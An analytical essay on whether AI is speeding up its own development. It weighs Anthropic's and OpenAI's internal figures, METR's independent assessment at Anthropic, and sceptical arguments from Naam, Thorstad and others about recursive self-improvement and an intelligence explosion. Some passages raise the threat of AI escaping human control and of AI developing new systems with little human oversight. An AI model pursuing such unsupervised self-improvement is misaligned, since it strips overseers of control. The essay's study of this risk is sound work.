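Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that this feedback loop has already started, and that AI may be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark are more guarded in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. They write that Anthropic has not reached full recursive self-improvement and that it is not inevitable, though it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. So for the present, all three claim only assisted self-improvement. They think AI already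 makes AI progress noticeably faster and will help more as the models get better.

### The workforce argument

Chan and colleagues start from a thought experiment. If an AI company had only a tenth of its researchers, or if they all worked at a tenth of their speed, its models would presumably improve much more slowly. Research labour therefore affects how fast models improve, and AI adds to that labour by getting better at research tasks and cheaper to run. The extra labour produces a better and cheaper model, which adds more labour.

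Older technologies have loops like this too. Engineers design chips with software that runs on chips, so better chips help them design better ones. But the engineers still do most of the designing, and a faster computer speeds up only the computation. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it takes over more research tasks as it improves, so each improvement speeds up a larger part of the work.

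The thought experiment supports less than it seems to, because losing nine in ten researchers could cripple a company even if having ten times as many would mostly lengthen the queue for the same chips. Chan and colleagues recognise this and list what works against the loop: ideas get harder to find, experiments need chips and data, some tasks may resist automation, and training runs take months. They conclude from mixed evidence that the loop could overcome these obstacles.

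Their estimate that one company could run millions of AI researchers is simple enough to check:

1. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one.
2. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which is roughly a human working day.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 2 × 10^7, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers.

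The second step could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million researchers. It also assumes that the AI is expert-level and that OpenAI uses all the computing power it has for running models on research, leaving none for customers. If the company set aside 1 per cent for research, the central estimate would fall to 200,000, still far more than its human research staff. The calculation also leaves out the chips that 200,000 researchers would want for their experiments, which is probably the more serious omission.

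This workforce could also grow quickly without any new chips. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of a fixed level of language model performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. At the slowest rate, the same budget would run a hundred times as many AI researchers after about two years, and at the fastest, after about eight months. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Some of the fall in price came from better hardware, so growth through software improvements alone would take longer.

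AI research may also be among the first kinds of work that AI can take over completely. Almost all of it happens on computers, and many of its results can be scored. The companies know this work better than any other, hold detailed records of how their own staff do it, and would gain a large advantage over competitors by automating it.

### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic divides the building of a model into engineering, such as writing code and keeping training runs going, and research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Its engineering figures have had the most attention. By May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before Anthropic first released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much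 code per day as in 2024, after four years in which that number had stayed flat.

Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used standard economic models to estimate what the figure implies. If the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, all the models suggest that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The new code may now be roughly as good as the old, because many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 but about equal by the middle of 2026. It is less clear whether Claude's code is as concise.

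Some of this output is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that together reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because no engineer was going to spend that long on them.

Three of Anthropic's tests come closer to research. In one, which resembles AlphaEvolve's work on kernels, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small network and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against treating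 the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how inefficient the original code was. Comparing the models with each other and with people is more informative.

In another experiment, agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of computing and a combined 800 hours of work. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

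The last test measured judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then decided whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64 per cent in April 2026.

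Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so the 64 per cent figure doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is some evidence that Claude is improving at this, and Favaro and Clark present it as an early signal.

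They expect readers to object that people still choose what to work on, and that this choice matters most. They answer that most progress in AI is incremental. Researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at much of that. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. So even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, each researcher can direct far more work than before. This is a good argument for faster progress but a weaker one for progress that keeps accelerating, because the people who choose the problems would eventually set the pace. Anthropic already has a small version of this problem, since Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

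A measurement Anthropic published in September 2026 bears more directly on autonomy. Chan and colleagues report that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027 and is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation uses five months of data to project the following sixteen. AI probably took over the tasks that were easier to hand over first, so the remaining three-quarters may go more slowly.

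A share of 26 per cent would not by itself speed up research much. Suppose it means 26 per cent of the hours people would otherwise have worked, AI does this part instantly, and people do the rest at their old pace. The whole job then goes about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger speed-up has to come from AI helping people with the other 74 per cent.

### What OpenAI and Google report

For a risk report that METR published in May 2026, OpenAI and Google described how they use AI internally, and Chan and colleagues quote both. OpenAI reported that staff use AI in "practically all parts of the company", and that agents help to train, evaluate and secure its future models. Google reported using AI to some degree in almost all work that involves code, technical design or coming up with research ideas. Both statements describe how widely the companies use AI, which doesn't show how much it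 speeds up their work.

OpenAI published its own account of research acceleration in September 2026. Chan and colleagues cite it, along with work by METR and others, as evidence that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. In 2023, the best systems could only complete tasks that take a few seconds. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from METR's measurements of task length that AI could do research projects lasting several months by the middle of 2028. But OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

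The leaders of both companies describe automated research as still to come. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives OpenAI's target date as March 2028 and reports that the company believes it is making strong progress. OpenAI presumably doesn't think it has such a researcher now. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Clark likewise describes signs that AI progress will speed up in the coming years, contrary to what some people expect.

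### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All these figures come from companies measuring themselves. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees. The company gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and efficiency, internal surveys, and data on which staff had contributed to which advances, but withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

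METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and past progress relied on rapid growth in computing power. Going much faster would therefore probably require a large increase in something else. After seeing the data, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They limit this conclusion to well-specified tasks, and they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

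The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends quite heavily on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it made other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

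The acceleration is also clearer in models that the public can't use. Anthropic's estimate, published with its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. As thezvi concedes, someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

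METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, and its guess is about 80 per cent. It thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Staff told METR that AI helps more by assisting people than by working entirely by itself, though METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger part. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the finding in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR's assessment therefore supports the claim that the assisted process is under way and has a large effect, but it does not show that Anthropic has an autonomous one.

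METR also looked for obstacles that might stop further progress over the next twelve months, such as too little data, too little computing power for training and experiments, or a lack of better algorithms. It found no evidence of a serious obstacle, so it sees a significant risk that more capable models will accelerate progress further. METR is not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

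### How much of the acceleration AI explains

METR's guess of 80 per cent may mean that four-fifths of the extra speed would disappear without AI. The measured pace is 1.9 times the old one, so the extra is 0.9, and removing four-fifths of that (0.72) leaves 1.18. On this reading, without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplies that pace by about 1.6.

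The result varies considerably with the inputs. METR is more confident that AI accounts for most of the acceleration than that it accounts for 80 per cent, so the table also shows the result for a 50 per cent share.

| Measured pace (old pace = 1) | Pace without AI, if AI explains half | AI multiplies pace by | Pace without AI, if AI explains 80 per cent | AI multiplies pace by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
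| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.36 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 1.61 |
| 2.8 | 1.90 | 1.47 | 1.36 | 2.06 |

These multipliers probably understate AI's effect slightly, because Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI during the earlier period. They are also based on the assumption that the effects of the different causes add up. If better tools and better ideas multiply each other's effects, no single division between them is correct.

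Staff surveys can't settle whether the process has begun. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a gain in one person's productivity does not raise the company's by the same amount.

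Researchers disagree widely about how much faster AI progresses when AI companies' staff become more productive. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the gain in engineering speed at 1.6 times but the gain in overall AI progress at only 1.15 or 1.2 times. The second figure is lower because engineering is just one part of the labour, experiments also need computing power, and some progress comes from larger training runs. When Anthropic's staff were reporting that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive, the company estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up people's work about fivefold would be enough. Because these estimates differ so much, METR's approach of measuring the models'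 progress directly seems better.

A multiplier of 1.6 still doesn't show that the process feeds on itself. If it stayed at 1.6, Anthropic's models would improve faster than they would without AI, but at a steady rate. For this view to be right, the multiplier has to keep rising as the models improve. METR thinks AI's contribution has grown over time, but it is hard to tell from a single year of faster progress whether the loop is getting stronger or progress has stepped up once to a new level.

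Progress has sped up by this much at least once before. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, finds that the index's best score began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. That was roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So one change in how companies train models may have nearly doubled the pace, without AI doing much of the research. However, METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the speed-up METR found at Anthropic comes on top of that earlier change.

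### Whether benchmarks exaggerate the acceleration

Benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, and much real work has neither. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI reports that it tried six models on real tasks from its own work in November 2026 and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models in its index. Controlled trials have also found smaller gains than developers report. METR (2026) found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19 per cent in early 2025, and its later trials suggest a speed-up but can't establish its size.

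This is a strong objection to inferring from a benchmark score that a model can replace a researcher. It weakens METR's estimate less, because that estimate compares two rates of improvement on the same scale. If benchmarks always exaggerated ability to the same degree, both rates would be too high but their ratio would stay the same. The benchmarks would show a false acceleration only if the exaggeration had grown since October 2025.

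Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable answers, so if Anthropic came to rely on it more, its models may have improved faster on benchmarks than at anything else. METR gives the index's focus on such tasks as one reason it may be overestimating the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR also saw evidence that the index has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects, and that some growth rates have risen again recently.

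Much of AI research is work with checkable answers, so a model that improved only at making code faster and running well-defined experiments would still speed up the building of the next one, even if it remained poor at most office work. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that Anthropic's models are becoming more useful in general at twice the old rate, but it gives less reason to doubt that they are speeding up AI research.

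### Whether the companies' interests explain the claim

Anthropic stands to gain if people believe that its models will soon improve very quickly. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company was worth almost a trillion dollars and preparing to sell shares to the public when it published *When AI builds itself*. According to Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, called recursive self-improvement a "hype train" that the big AI companies were all jumping on. The paper by Chan and colleagues is not independent support for Anthropic's account, since Clark co-wrote both.

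This is a good reason not to rely on the companies' choice of figures, but it doesn't explain METR's result very well. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though it receives free use of the companies' models. It has also criticised Anthropic, judging in May 2026 that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

Anthropic publicly understated how much AI was speeding up its work, whereas a company trying to impress investors would more likely have overstated it. Its public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly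 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration overall.

But Anthropic may also have had a reason to round down. It has promised to watch for a dramatic acceleration of this kind. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The company's interests could therefore bias the figure either way, so one can't correct for them just by assuming that the true figure is lower.

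The redactions are a bigger problem. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and which conclusions depended on it. But METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement where more evidence would help most. OpenAI and Google have had no assessment of this kind, so the case that they too have sped up depends mainly on their own reports.

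## The view that no present system is close

A company can use AI to double the pace at which its models improve and still be far from a process that keeps accelerating by itself. Sceptics point to that gap but make different claims. Some say that no product now in use could start an intelligence explosion. Others say that no system built with today's methods could, however much computing power it had. A few say that no system ever could. People often confuse these claims and treat a weakness in today's chatbots as evidence about all future machines.

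Hardly anyone disputes that no current product is close to producing the singularity, and inspecting what each application can change, check and pay for is enough to establish this. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic sees a 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, some AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement. His forecast implies that none can do so now.

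The claim about methods needs more support. Today's methods are, roughly, to train large networks to predict text, improve them with reinforcement learning and run them as agents. A sceptic has to show both that these methods lack something that more of the same won't supply and that systems built with them can't find it themselves. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, describes people who think language models mainly match patterns in earlier work and are badly suited to the conceptual leaps that improvement requires. Others think that even unimaginative systems can draw on enough human ideas to quickly build and test systems unlike themselves. If so, progress could continue after language models reach their limits, because they might already have helped to find their replacement.

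To show that nothing could produce an intelligence explosion, a sceptic needs a limit that applies to every possible design and takes effect before machines far surpass people. A later limit would not prevent a singularity in the futurist sense.

### Naam's calculation

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, made the most detailed recent case against today's methods in a September 2026 guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog. Naam expects very fast progress and expects AI to improve itself without people at some point, but he doubts that even this would lead to runaway improvement.

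Naam starts with how long AI can work unaided inside a company. OpenAI sorted its agents' research tasks by how long they would take a person. Even on tasks of under 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without human help only 86 per cent of the time. Their success rate was 80 per cent for tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas Claude Mythos Preview achieved that rate on tasks of about three hours in METR's coding benchmark. Naam also cites an Anthropic chart in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of research and development tasks but completes none autonomously.

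A self-improving system would have to complete many such tasks in sequence. If each step succeeded 86 per cent of the time and any failure ruined the whole chain, a chain of ten steps would succeed 22 per cent of the time. An agent that noticed its failures and tried again would do much better, so unreliability matters most in work where failures are hard to spot.

Naam next notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. A 124-fold rise is about seven doublings, so each doubling of token use went with about 7 per cent more experiments. OpenAI itself had warned, in a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep up with its usage figures.

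The comparison makes the returns look worse than they are, because the starting point was so low. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, the median researcher used coding agents only sparingly at the start of the year. If agents did 1 per cent of the research work then, a 124-fold rise would take their contribution from 0.01 to 1.24, and the total from 1 to 2.23. Getting 1.6 times as many experiments from 2.23 times as much work is still a diminishing return, but a fairly ordinary one. The count also doesn't measure whether the experiments got better.

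Naam's third observation is that just maintaining the pace of progress takes more and more resources. Larger training runs and longer thinking time both bring steeply diminishing returns, and he notes that Anthropic describes more powerful AI as key to keeping up the current pace. Some of AI's help may therefore only offset the growing difficulty of making discoveries.

He then calibrates a model of the feedback loop to measured data and concludes that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. We can think of a loop as sustaining itself if an improvement in AI leads, through the research that the better AI does, to another improvement at least as large. Naam stresses that returns diminish at every step, and such losses multiply. Here is an invented example:

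1. A new model is 10 per cent better than the last.
2. It does 5 per cent more useful research.
3. This produces 2.5 per cent more discoveries.
4. The discoveries make the next model 1.25 per cent better.

Each step passes on half of the gain, so the loop returns only an eighth of what went in. That would make it eight times too weak to sustain itself, which is within Naam's range. All the later rounds together would add less than 0.2 per cent, and progress would stop unless people or new chips produced another gain.

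Naam calls his calibration tentative. It depends heavily on the assumption that returns would stay about as poor if AI did all the research. The data come from research in which people still set the direction and rescue failed work. Removing people would raise the returns if agents produce few extra experiments because people can't supervise any more of them, but not if the agents are waiting for chips. OpenAI has cautioned that the supply of computing power may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run, which supports Naam's view.

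Progress also depends on how much extra copies of an AI researcher contribute. In a follow-up post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam says that Chan and colleagues assume doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, for a given level of software. In the experiments he reviews, larger teams of agents bring far smaller gains on hard problems. The gains look logarithmic or worse, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents adds no more than the last one did.

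But he accepts that agents can solve many separate problems faster, with output on independent jobs growing in proportion to the number of agents. So the result depends on what kind of progress AI research requires. If most progress is incremental, as Favaro and Clark say, a company can divide the work among a very large number of agents. Naam expects a self-sustaining loop to need repeated conceptual breakthroughs, and he finds it hard to see even billions of copies of today's models producing them.

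### Whether the November figures change the result

Smith's summary of the debate, Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, lists among Naam's arguments that AI progress showed no sign yet of accelerating. That is now hard to maintain for Anthropic. In its assessment of the company, published in November after Naam had made his calculation, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

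Naam answers in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of the acceleration in the public record reflects Anthropic catching up with the leading companies. He also cites economists who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so the extra spending would have to have helped in some other way, perhaps by funding more experiments.

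OpenAI's progress gives the catching-up explanation some support. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch estimates that the industry-wide trend has been 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's pace is only 17 per cent higher, even though its researchers use agents very heavily. The comparison is rough because it sets one company against the whole industry and the two periods overlap.

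We can't infer how strong the loop is from faster progress alone. To show that Naam's figure is too pessimistic, we would need to know how much extra research each model improvement produced, and how much further improvement that research produced.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), bears more directly on his inputs. It estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

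Naam draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same update. He calculates that the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80 per cent of the time is still only about 16 minutes, even after he allows for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. For Google, he puts it at about nine minutes.

Both accounts can be right, because the agents' success rate falls quite slowly as tasks get longer. They succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a quarter of an hour, and 50 per cent of the time on tasks that take probably around two hours. A 50 per cent success rate is good enough when a program can check the results, since at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 87.5 per cent of the time. It is much less useful when a person has to find the errors, or when an error is discovered only after months of training.

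Some of the gap between benchmarks and company work also comes from METR's way of measuring task length. METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. He puts the benchmark-based estimates at 33 times the figure for OpenAI and 41 times the figure for Google. A full factor of ten would reduce those gaps to about three times and four times.

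The update more clearly supports Naam on where ideas come from. OpenAI's staff said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Researchers working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some solutions jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

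Many forecasters took METR's report as a reason to expect full automation sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi describes several such revisions and sees a substantial chance, though under 50 per cent, of AI in 2027 that could fully automate AI research. Naam's case is weaker than it was in September, because one of his arguments no longer holds for Anthropic and agents have become better at longer tasks. But the new evidence doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. The figure of five to ten could be some way off in either direction, and Naam himself says people should keep updating it.

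### Whether "self" is the wrong word

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, which could be a question about wording or about speed. Salvaggio argues that each automated loop depends on a signal that stands in for human judgement on a particular task, and that a model can't yet generate equally good signals for every part of its own design. People therefore still supply much of the judgement, so it is a bit misleading to call this a machine improving itself.

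Giving the process a better name would not slow it down, however. The growth equation contains research effort, computing power and efficiency, and its result is the same whether a system improves itself or a different system. A firm whose models made its research faster and faster could produce an explosion even if nobody thought of the firm as a self.

The speed of the process depends on what it includes. A program that edits its own tools can complete a round in minutes, but a company also has to wait for training runs, human decisions and chip deliveries, so the speed of a company's loop can't be estimated from a program's. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose writer works at OpenAI, makes a related distinction between weak recursion, in which a technology is a key input into its own production, and strong recursion. The writer regards weak recursion as a longstanding practice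 in AI and objects to handing AI the development of new systems with little or no human oversight.

Another of Salvaggio's objections is plainly about speed. Agents usually run as many copies with the same training, so without varied input they may converge on the same tasks and ideas. Salvaggio compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. One piece of evidence comes from an evaluation in which researchers graded AI attempts at the questions in their own unpublished papers. The agents persisted with approaches that were obviously failing. If a million copies share the same blind spots, the last few hundred thousand won't add much, which would help explain the poor returns that Naam finds for large teams.

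The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will soon make progress in AI research as it has in mathematics. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he argues that both fields have checkable results and plenty of discoveries that are easy for a persistent system that can connect ideas from neighbouring areas. This answer is reasonable for well-defined experiments, but less convincing for choosing which experiments to run, because it may take months to learn whether a choice was good.

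Data could be another weak point of today's methods. Models need far more examples than people do to learn something, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that fixing this will probably require new paradigms. Optimists reply, according to the same article, that AI could first automate software research and then develop a learning method as efficient as a person's. So data shortages support the claim about methods only if they stop AI's progress before AI can help find a better method.

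### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the idea of self-improving machines quickly becoming far more intelligent than people rests on implausible assumptions about growth. His reasons apply to future designs as well as present ones. Good ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Bottlenecks hold a process back when some of its parts don't improve along with the rest. Software also faces physical limits because it runs on hardware that takes up space and uses energy.

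These reasons put the burden of proof on people who expect an explosion, since it is unusual for growth to keep accelerating, but they don't prove that an explosion is impossible. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, published a simple mathematical example that shows why the burden matters. Suppose a machine improves itself at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. It improves faster as it becomes more intelligent, but after time T its intelligence has grown only in proportion to about T log T. Between time 1,000 and time 2,000, its intelligence increases by a factor of 2.2, whereas linear growth would double it. If the rate were proportional to intelligence itself, growth would be exponential.

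So Good was wrong to say "unquestionably", though the example doesn't show that AI design follows a logarithm. Its author finds it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess, but nobody has settled the question.

Defenders of the hypothesis largely accept that the debate should be about diminishing returns. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the returns on reinvesting intelligence in further improvement as the key issue. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* takes Thorstad's objection about ideas into account. It argues that soon after AI can replace human researchers, companies could run so many AI researchers that progress would be much faster than today, even if it didn't accelerate further. Whether it then accelerates depends on the returns to research, and Thorstad's objection can't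 settle that without numbers.

The objection about bottlenecks depends on how long they last. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes a loop that loses part of each gain to friction. It also discusses the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that progress slows as a subject becomes more complicated. As with the tenth of the work left to humans, described in the first section, an explosion would require AI to take over one slow task after another. Some of these tasks are not technical. The Hindustan Times gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

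Physical limits are the weakest of Thorstad's reasons if the question is whether people could lose track of events, because the ceiling may be far above human ability. Yudkowsky has argued that there is plenty of room for improvement, since neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and evolution put the brain together haphazardly. The economist Robin Hanson replied, in *What Core Argument?* on Overcoming Bias, that we can't infer from this room how easily anyone could find many powerful improvements quickly. That seems right, and it means that knowing a ceiling exists, or how far away it is, wouldn't let us predict how fast machines would approach it.

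Hanson was answering a much more extreme claim than most people in the field now defend. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky predicted a local jump in ability over weeks or hours, which Hanson estimated would take about 60 doublings. Hanson wrote that the feedback loop would have to be much stronger than everything that dampens it. Naam's calculation is a modern attempt to measure the same balance. But evidence against 60 doublings in a week is only weak evidence against ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, in a year.

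### What AI researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about these questions in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

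Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement. Seventeen described much the same route: AI gets good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally completes whole research cycles. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought gradual improvements would be enough to get there, while academics more often doubted today's methods because they saw fundamental obstacles that need conceptual breakthroughs.

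In sixteen interviews, participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. They mentioned limited computing power in eleven interviews and limited data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad. A doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, whereas models tend to learn what is typical.

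Participants also offered explanations for each group's opinion. One former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen successive arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. A doctoral student said that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk ridicule. Sceptics said that companies have to impress investors. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies, which may partly explain the split. Opinions also varied within each group. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual and visible.

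Despite doubts about an explosion, 20 of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would bring on other dangers sooner or that institutions would fail to keep up, and either could happen without runaway growth.

The numbers don't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom about one in seven took part, and they found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and personal connections. Their definition of an intelligence explosion required only exponential growth that no longer needs people, a lower standard than the ever-faster growth that Naam and Thorstad doubt. The interviews also ended just before October 2025, when METR's measurement of Anthropic's acceleration begins.

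## The view that progress can speed up without a singularity

Even a feedback loop several times stronger than the one Naam measured might never produce a singularity in the mathematical sense. The fullest argument for this is in Ord's August 2026 paper on the most explosive kinds of growth that recursive self-improvement could bring. Ord accepts that AI might improve faster than exponentially. But ability could reach infinity by a finite date only if the rounds of improvement also kept getting shorter, quickly and without any minimum length, and Ord doubts that they can.

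### Why the usual equation runs to infinity

If computing power stays fixed, the growth equation in the first section comes down to

dA/dt = k · A^p

where A is the efficiency or ability of AI, k is a constant and p is the exponent. Growth is exponential when p is 1. When p is higher, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so the doubling times have a finite total, as in the earlier example with returns to research of 1.5. Even at p = 1.1, where each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the last, infinitely many take only about 15 times as long as the first. At that point the curve becomes vertical. Mathematicians call the vertical line it approaches an asymptote.

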